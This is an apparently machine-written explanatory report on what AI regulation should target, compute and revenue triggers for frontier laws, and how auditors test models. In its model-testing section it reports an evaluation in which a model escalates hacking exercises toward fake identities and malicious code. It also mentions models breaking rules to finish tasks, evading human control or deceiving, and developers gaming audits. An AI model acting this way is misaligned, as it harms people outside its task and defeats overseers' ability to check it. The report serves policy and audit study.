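# What AI regulation should target: models, data and deployment, or the companies responsible, and which of these can be audited

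## What a rule can target and what makes a target auditable

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A regulatory target is the thing on which a rule places its requirements. The debate keeps returning to four possible targets: the trained model, the data used to build it, the use that somebody makes of it, and the company that is responsible for it. The choice affects who has to comply and what an inspector would have to examine, and some targets are much easier to examine than others.

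### One hiring tool under four rules

Suppose a retail chain receives nine thousand applications for three hundred warehouse jobs. Its recruiters cannot read them all, so the chain pays a software vendor for a screening tool. The tool scores each CV and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the top six hundred. The tool uses a large AI developer's language model, which the vendor pays to access. The vendor adds its own written instructions (prompts), a filter that removes photographs, and a scoring scale tuned on the chain's records of past hires.

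The model here is the trained network alone. The system is the whole screening tool, meaning the model together with its prompts, filters and other software. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on real tasks, here the retail chain. The deployment context consists of the warehouse jobs, the applicants, the recruiters who read the list, and any safeguards around them. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, uses similar terms. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, separately defines an AI system, a general-purpose AI model, a deployer, and a "downstream provider", which is a firm that builds a model into a system, as the vendor does. The Act's term "provider" is broader than "developer" and also covers the vendor.

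A rule on the model would require the developer to test the language model, probably before release, and report the results. The tests might look for dangerous capabilities, or for differences in how the model treats names common in different ethnic groups. The rule would require nothing of the chain. But the tests would not show how the screening tool ranks warehouse applicants, because the vendor added its prompts and scoring scale later.

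A rule on data would cover the developer's training text and the chain's old hiring records, which different firms hold. Someone would have to document where the hiring records came from and check them for gaps and bias. If managers passed over older applicants for a decade, a tool tuned on their decisions may well do the same. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) works through a similar recruitment case, in which the auditor would ask whether the personnel department had defined what counts as a correct label in the training data and whether more than one person had checked the labels.

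A rule on use would apply because the tool sorts job applicants, whatever model it uses. The vendor and the chain might have to assess the risks, tell applicants that software scores them, and compare selection rates across groups. EU law regulates hiring this way, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page names CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. The rules for such uses have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, now says the rules for high-risk uses like this one start on 2 December 2027.

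A rule on the company would concern how an organisation conducts itself. The developer might have to show who can halt a release, or how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. For the chain and the vendor, such a rule would cover more ordinary matters. Ema and colleagues give the example of a firm whose internal rules set a minimum accuracy for any program it releases. An auditor of the firm would check that every program it released met the minimum, without having to judge whether the hiring decisions were good.

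Each of the four targets has supporters. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that advocates of use rules want to leave developers free to experiment, while advocates of model rules want to put the burden on developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules on large frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models, because they think that many of the serious risks come from a developer's activities as a whole and that legislators can keep track of a handful of firms more easily than a technology that changes every few months. The motive for data rules is that faults in the data can pass into whatever a company trains on it, and Ema and colleagues treat the validity of training data as essential to an AI audit. Supporters of different targets are sometimes concerned with different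 dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on stolen algorithms, deceptive models and biological weapons. They set aside narrow systems that perform a single task, and they accept that some rules on particular uses may be warranted, so one could agree with them about frontier developers and still want a use rule for the retail chain.

### Trigger, duty and check

Much of the confusion about what to target comes from treating three choices as one. A law needs a trigger, which determines whom it covers; a duty, which is what those people or companies must do; and a check, in which someone examines evidence to find out whether they did it.

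Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish a rule's trigger from its substance. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. Its trigger was a property of the model, the amount of computation used to train it (whether this is a good trigger is disputed). Its substance was a set of duties on the developer, which would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", including mass casualties and damage above $500 million. As one of the bill's checks, the state's attorney general could have sought damages after the event if a developer's failure to comply led to such a harm.

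A law can combine a model-based trigger with duties that have little to do with models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would cover any developer that has trained at least one sufficiently large model, and would then regulate its risky activities generally, including its internal governance and its defences against insiders. A law can also use a fact about the company as the trigger and impose duties about its models. For example, it could require any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development to publish an up-to-date specification of how each of its public models should behave.

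The AI Act mixes targets in the hiring case as well. The screening tool falls under the high-risk rules because its intended purpose is recruitment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the duties that follow, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logging. A trigger based on use thus leads to duties about data and the vendor's procedures. The main check is a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and monitoring continues once the tool is on the market. A separate part of the Act covers the developer of the underlying language model and regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The term "use-based" therefore describes only one of the Act's triggers.

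Two laws with the same trigger and duty could still differ greatly in how they check compliance. If both require the vendor to prevent discrimination, one might have an official read the vendor's written policy, while the other has testers submit several thousand invented CVs and measure the system's outputs. Lawmakers also have to decide whether the check happens before release or only after harm, a choice that has its own literature.

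### Audit, certification and accountability

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines an audit as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with relevant principles, regulations or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system, so the word "audit" alone does not specify what was examined. Verma and colleagues add that an audit is independent. This narrower sense is more useful here, so an audit will mean an examination by an independent party of whether a system or company meets a stated standard. When the vendor's own engineers test the screening tool, that is an internal review, though it may be a very good one. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely disclose the results.

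An audit can lead to certification, a formal statement that the system or company has met the standard, usually valid for a fixed period. A certificate does not show how thorough the audit was, so some auditors also grade how much confidence their conclusion deserves. The AI Act's list of definitions includes neither "audit" nor "certification". A conformity assessment under the Act is not necessarily an audit in the narrow sense. Mökander and colleagues examined the 2021 draft, which allowed some providers to rely on internal checks, and asked for stronger safeguards when providers do so.

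Audits are meant to serve accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes this as a relationship with two sides. An actor must explain and defend what it has done to a forum, meaning a person or body that can question the actor and judge its answers, and that judgement may have consequences for the actor. If the retail chain only publishes its selection rates on its website, Bovens would call that transparency but not accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the figures. The relationship counts as accountability if an employment regulator can demand the figures, question the chain about them and fine it.

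Bovens also observes that the body that exposes a failing need not be the one that punishes it. Public audit offices can uncover waste and recommend improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister. AI auditors are in much the same position. If an auditor finds that the screening tool marks down older applicants, whether the chain has to change anything depends on who reads the auditor's report and what powers they have. An accountability mechanism is therefore any arrangement that makes an actor explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences, and an audit can be one part of it.

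### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. For the hiring tool, the auditor might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores.

White-box access lets the auditor study the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular CV). The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether that brings out hidden abilities. Grey-box access covers a range of levels between black-box and white-box. At the level closest to white-box, the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights, which appeals to developers who worry about theft.

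Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company made and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. It also includes help from the company's staff.

Outside-the-box access cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger than the other kinds. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor with full access to a network still cannot evaluate its training data, and needs more than documents to run even a simple test on the model. So the right kind of access depends on the target. To check whether recruiters follow the chain's policy on overriding scores, an auditor needs records and interviews, not the model's weights. An auditor comparing scores across groups may learn a lot from black-box access, but it must be access to the tool as the chain has configured it, because tests of the developer's bare language model would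 not measure that tool's scores.

### Five tests of auditability

Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of AI systems to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards. The idea also applies to a data set or a company, where the question is how far an outsider can establish whether it complies. Five tests help answer this: a clear standard, observable evidence, findings that stay true, resistance to tampering and bearable cost. These tests are this report's own way of organizing the debate and do not come from any law or professional code.

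With a clear standard, an auditor knows what would count as a failure. "The tool must be fair" is not clear enough. Ema and colleagues point out that fairness to individuals (treating similar applicants alike) and fairness between groups (such as men and women) are separate measures, and a tool may not be able to satisfy both. Official standards are arriving slowly. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

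An audit requires observable evidence, but in hiring some of that evidence never exists. The chain can find out how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so Ema and colleagues conclude that an employer can check the tool's accuracy in only some cases.

Audit findings have to stay true long enough to be useful. If a vendor retrains a CV-screening tool in March, a CV that passed during the February audit may fail in April. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as, roughly, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, but someone still has to notice that a change meets this definition.

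Resistance to tampering depends on how easily the audited company can rig the result. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Finally, an audit costs money and requires people who are scarce. Ema and colleagues note that an AI audit requires auditing skill as well as technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and that few people have all of these. The screening tool also involves at least three firms, and perhaps subcontractors, and it may be unclear which of them pays for the audit.

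A target can meet one criterion at the expense of another. If a regulator publishes the exact pairs of CVs it will use, the standard is very clear, but the vendor can tune the tool to pass. Auditing the tool after every update would keep the findings current, but a vendor that updates monthly would pay for twelve audits a year.

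## Deciding who is covered: training compute or company spending

A law on the most capable AI models needs a rule for deciding which models or companies it covers. Since 2023 lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOPs, and California's is ten times that, 10^26. Some critics would instead look at the company, particularly how much it spends on AI research.

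### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers used training compute as a stand-in for capability because they worried about what future models might do, such as help somebody plan a biological attack, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two American think tanks held on frontier AI, report that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest models at the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold would also exempt small developers.

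A developer can also estimate training compute in advance. It chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so it can predict early on whether the law will apply, as Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. If the trigger were based on test scores, the developer would not know until training was well under way. But Bullock and colleagues also warn that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can stray from its purpose.

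Toner and Fist expected developers to game compute thresholds. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so many people split a large payment into several small ones. A developer that faces expensive duties above a compute threshold has a similar reason to count its compute in a way that keeps the total below it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor revoked, defined the models it covered partly by their dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons. But its reporting requirements used a simple, provisional threshold that any laboratory could apply. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

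California's legislators then tried to correct for the compute threshold's weaknesses in SB 1047, which was vetoed. Bullock and colleagues compare two versions of the bill. The version the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024. The second clause would have caught efficient models that reached the same ability with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this clause and added a cost floor to exclude cheaper models, so that a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs.

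### The triggers in December 2026

The EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, which puts it in a more strictly regulated class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the provider can contest this classification, and the European Commission can add a model to the class on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can also revise the threshold without a new act of parliament.

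The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's guidelines as calling compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission still considers it the best approach for now.

The developer makes the first estimate of a model's training compute. When a model meets the 10^25 threshold or looks set to, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its estimate and method (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers it can use to challenge the estimate. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,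 whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

California now uses both training compute and revenue to decide which developers its rules cover. SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while other frontier developers have lighter duties.

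The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million as a concession to the bill's opponents, and also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will have to act for them to take effect. California's threshold is therefore harder to update than the EU's.

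New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) originally covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted a law modelled on both states' laws in July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

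New York adds a way to see which companies accept that the law covers them. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state to publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a rival or a journalist can notice a missing name. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" company. The attorney general can also seek further penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

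### Counting to 10^26

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a standard language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. The computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how each parameter should change.

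Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). The estimated training compute is 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the American threshold and nearly ten times the European one.

This covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives rewards for success. If this later training makes up 10% of the total, pretraining is the other 90%, and the total is 9.6 × 10^25 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.07 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold.

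Ball and Ramakrishnan report that when compute thresholds first appeared, the standard view was that pretraining took roughly 99% of the compute budget. At that ratio, the model in the example would have stayed under the threshold, at 9.7 × 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, observers estimated that later training took 10 to 20% of the budget, and many expected that share to grow. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act address this with identical wording that counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

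Neither definition has a rule for synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Suppose that an existing model, also with 400 billion parameters, wrote 6 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model is not learning from it, so the synthetic text took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Adding this to pretraining gives 1.008 × 10^26, which is above the threshold even before any later training. The EU count does include generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

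Restarted runs raise the same difficulty. Large training runs often fail partway, and the developer goes back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the failure. Repeating 5% of the work in the example adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which again brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26. One could argue that the abandoned steps should not count because they left no trace in the finished model, or that they should because the developer plainly used that computing power to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related question about a new training technique that the developer tries on the model without visible gain.

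They warned that states might answer such questions differently, so a model would be covered in one state but not in another. New York has reduced that risk by copying California's definition, but officials in the two states could still reach different answers to the questions it leaves open.

An auditor could not settle any of this from the finished model. The auditor could count the parameters from the weights, but could not tell how many tokens the developer trained the model on, how often the run failed, or who wrote the training text. That would require outside-the-box access: logs of the tokens processed at each step, the history of checkpoints, a list of every later training run, and a record of which data came from which model. The auditor would also need budgets and bookings for computing time to check the developer's plans before training starts, since both states' definitions cover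 a developer that "intends to use" more than the threshold amount.

Hardware records offer a separate check. If the developer trained on chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and averaged 40% of that speed, pretraining would have taken about 67 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for 93 days, and the data centre's bills should be consistent with that. This check would expose a developer that reported half its real compute. It would not settle a close case, because an average of 42% instead of 40% would put the total at 1.008 × 10^26 operations. A compute threshold therefore provides a clear standard and observable evidence for models well above or below it, but neither for models within a few per cent of it.

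SB 1047's cost floor would have made the audit even harder. Including 10% for later training, the example takes about 74 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $148 million, which exceeds the $100 million floor, but at $1.30 it costs $96 million and the same model would not be covered. SB 53 has no cost floor, but it requires the Department of Technology to consider in its yearly review whether someone other than the developer can verify that a definition applies.

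Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute (Mayer Brown, 2025). For the model in the example, a third of the pretraining compute alone is 3.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company does not know the original's compute and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is about a tenth of the threshold in this example.

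Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, could make a capable model look cheap to train. The EU guidelines add the large model's compute to the small one's, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The first version of New York's law covered a distilled model if its own compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended law has no distillation clause.

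### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that better rules for counting compute would not fix the compute trigger. They don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses all the time, but they think training compute has been getting worse as a proxy.

Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, whereas many people had expected the company's next frontier model to be a much larger successor to GPT-4. It did significantly better than other frontier models, especially in mathematics and coding. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Within months o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-sized o1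 in mathematics and coding.

Models of this kind also do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. Some of their ability therefore comes from inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A limit on training compute does not account for this, or for a developer running hundreds of small models in parallel on one task.

This is good evidence that training compute ranks models badly, but weaker evidence that a threshold picks out the wrong companies, since the firms that make strong small models tend to train very large ones too. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold lawmakers set today. They worry that many ordinary models will also pass it, and that regulators with little technical staff will spend their time on those.

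It would be hard to drop the proxy and instead cover any model that has a dangerous property, such as a settled tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts do not agree on how to measure such properties, which may first appear during training, when measurement is hardest. This approach would also discourage developers from testing for dangerous properties, because finding one would bring new legal duties. That is a serious drawback, since the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. The EU's power to designate models is less exposed to this problem because the Commission can run its own evaluations, though it still has to know where to look.

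Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a problem with the phrase "new model". Many laws would require a report whenever a developer releases one, but developers constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage their existing models. A strict definition would require a report for every small adjustment, and a loose one could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and also before any major decision that could add serious risk. Nobody would then have to decide what counts as a new model. California, however, requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A large developer's published plan must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the company has a good deal of control over which modifications count.

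Finally, some risks do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a valuable training algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risks would depend on the developer's other software and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with one highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Each may be tolerable alone, but they could be dangerous together, and testing them separately would not reveal that.

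They compare AI developers to banks. A manufacturer's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms themselves. A widely used AI system looks more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuing work by the company that runs it.

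However, the arguments about insiders, internal use and new models mainly concern what a law should require, and they don't show that spending should decide who it covers. A law with a compute trigger can also impose company-wide duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would bring many of the benefits they want. Their case for a spending trigger specifically is that compute is becoming a worse proxy and that companies change more slowly.

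### Testing the spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The definition of covered research is broad and includes work on models trained on large and varied data with the express or foreseeable aim of human-like range and reasoning. They offer the wording only as an illustration, and the amount could change.

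Measuring research spending would still take judgement. A company may use the same chips to train models at night and serve customers by day, and it may buy a data centre in one year and use it for five. Accountants would have to decide how much of each cost counts as research, and in which year. They have more practice at this than anyone has at counting FLOPs, and large companies already keep accounts for outside auditors. Revenue is even easier to measure, because no one has to decide which activities are research.

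A company might split itself up to stay under the spending threshold, for example by forming three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, for example through banking law's tests of common control, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry where only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Their answer is persuasive for a group under one owner, and SB 53 likewise includes affiliates when it measures a company's revenue.

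For compute, the California text counts the modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, but it doesn't add up the work of affiliates. If one subsidiary did the pretraining in the example and a sister company did the reinforcement learning, their lawyers could at least argue that neither had trained a model above 10^26. That argument is harder to make under New York's law, which defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert. California's definitions have no such clause.

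Hybrid triggers are a possible compromise. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, a law covering any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and also spends a certain amount on research. They regard hybrids as a sensible intermediate step that keeps some of compute's defects. SB 53, a hybrid that uses revenue instead of spending, keeps one of them because its main duties apply to a large developer's frontier models, those above 10^26. A separate small model with unusual abilities can fall outside those duties even though the law covers the company that trained it. If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, o1-mini might well have fallen outside them.

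Four invented developers show how far the triggers differ. The EU column assumes that each one offers its model in Europe.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOPs) | Annual revenue | Annual research spending | EU systemic-risk presumption | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 1.07 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Full duties | Yes |
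| Newcomer with one huge model | 1.07 × 10^26 | $200 million | $700 million | Yes | Lighter duties | No |
| Rich laboratory with efficient models | 5 × 10^25 | $20 million | $1.5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small firm with a distilled model | 8 × 10^24, not counting the model it imitates | $50 million | $100 million | Depends on the original model's compute | No | No |

The best argument for a spending trigger is the rich laboratory, which may do some of the most advanced research in the world but is missed by both American laws because it sells almost nothing and uses little compute for training. The compute test is still needed to cover the newcomer. A law that applied to companies meeting either test would cover both, but auditors would have to check two sets of figures.

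A test based on company size leaves out small firms, whose models may also become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread until many organisations well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They favour spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure while still regulating the largest developers, whose models would pose risks of their own. The findings in California's SB 53 also acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

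## Testing and inspecting the model

The language model inside the retail chain's hiring tool may also answer customers' questions at a bank, summarise case law and write software. If the model has a serious fault, all of those products may have it too. That is the clearest reason to regulate the model itself. An inspector who examines the model learns something about every product built on it, and the developer can correct the fault once instead of leaving each vendor to work around it.

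Training can also produce traits the developer did not intend. A developer that rewards a model for finishing tasks may end up with one that breaks rules to finish them. A vendor that adds prompts a year later did not cause this and may be unable to undo it. Users are also poorly placed to notice it. A recruiter, for example, sees one ranked list at a time and cannot tell how the model would act in a situation that comes up once in ten thousand tasks.

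*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this approach with ordinary safety engineering. Engineers have traditionally assessed a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Research on frontier models mostly concerns what the paper calls upstream safety, which covers hazards that don't depend on one application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb. Regulating the model assumes that upstream safety is worth checking separately.

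### From a property to a report

The auditor first chooses a property to test and sets a clear standard for it. For example, if a rule forbids an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) from interfering with computers outside its task, the auditor has to decide whether reading a stranger's public web page counts as interference.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, handled this by grading the model's conduct. Its report on a set of hacking exercises, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes five stages. In the mildest, the model only looks into an outside target, and in the most serious, it tries to deliver malicious code. The model does not affect people outside the exercise until it creates a fake identity.

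The auditor next examines the model's outputs, which requires a varied set of scenarios. AISI used software to generate 100 of them. In each one, the tested model received a hacking exercise with a named target and notes on its own earlier failed attempts. A second model simulated the replies of every computer that the first one tried to reach, so no real machine was at risk. Auditors run such scenarios repeatedly because the same prompt can lead to different behaviour. They usually have another model grade the transcripts, some of which contain nearly two thousand actions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied heavily on such grading in an investigation of its own and acknowledged that its staff could not check all the grades by hand.

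The number of runs limits what the auditor can conclude. If the model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. So 300 runs without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 would support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that performs a million tasks a day fails about a thousand times a day. The calculation assumes that real tasks resemble the test scenarios, and this assumption is often the weakest part of the audit.

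To find out what caused a model to fail, an auditor can go back to a point shortly before the failure, change one piece of information, and let the model continue from there many times. If the failures stop, that piece of information probably mattered. This works with black-box access, provided the auditor can edit the transcript.

An auditor with white-box access can also use methods from interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. A common tool is the probe, a small neural network that the auditor trains to recognise some property, such as lying, from the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders break the activations into many separate features, which people can sometimes interpret. In steering, the auditor adds a pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honest answers, and checks whether the model's replies change.

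Finally, the auditor writes a report. It should identify the exact version of the model, since the developer may soon change it, and state how many runs the auditor made, what access the developer allowed and which situations nobody tested. Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that every evaluation come with an "audit card" that records details like these.

### What extra access buys

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot test a model rigorously from its outputs alone. An auditor with the model's weights (white-box access) can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the answer, and use this to find a prompt that breaks the model instead of guessing. The auditor can also do interpretability work and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

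Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but they also see advantages in it. The auditor can try cases that have not yet arisen, use the same method on any kind of model, and easily query the software thousands of times. Cen and Alur also say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong, because a company that can tell an auditor's queries from a customer's could answer them differently.

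The two positions are compatible, because a minimum need not be sufficient. Lawmakers would like to know how much an audit gains from each further level of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three tasks. They used probes as stand-ins for auditors and varied how deep each probe's access to the model went, how many queries it received and how many parameters it had. The parameter count represented the auditor's computing resources. They ran every combination 64 times.

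| | Fairness gap | Altered responses | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
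| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

If a hiring tool recommended 60% of men and 40% of women, its fairness gap would be 0.20. For this task, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, on artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked group membership. They adjusted the training so that some classifiers had wide gaps and others narrow ones. They then trained the probes on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested them on 253 others. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access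 to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor's main problem is sampling. Suppose an auditor collects yes-or-no answers for 50 people in each group, and the model says yes to about half of them. The typical error in the estimated gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, which is half the gap in the hiring example. With 5,000 people in each group, the error falls to 0.01.

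In the task about altered responses, the developer runs the model on a different input from the one the auditor submitted and passes off the result as the answer. A hiring vendor could do this by scoring an older applicant's CV as though a younger person had sent it. Goyal and colleagues made the fraud hard to spot by replacing each query with the most similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

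They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen altered response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1. Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05, bringing the average to roughly 0.69. That is well above guessing, but a poor basis for accusing a company of fraud over a single answer.

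A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which input produced it. A probe given only predictions would have to learn the whole model well enough to predict the right answer before it could detect a substituted input. The model's early layers are more useful because they probably still carry information about the input that later layers have lost.

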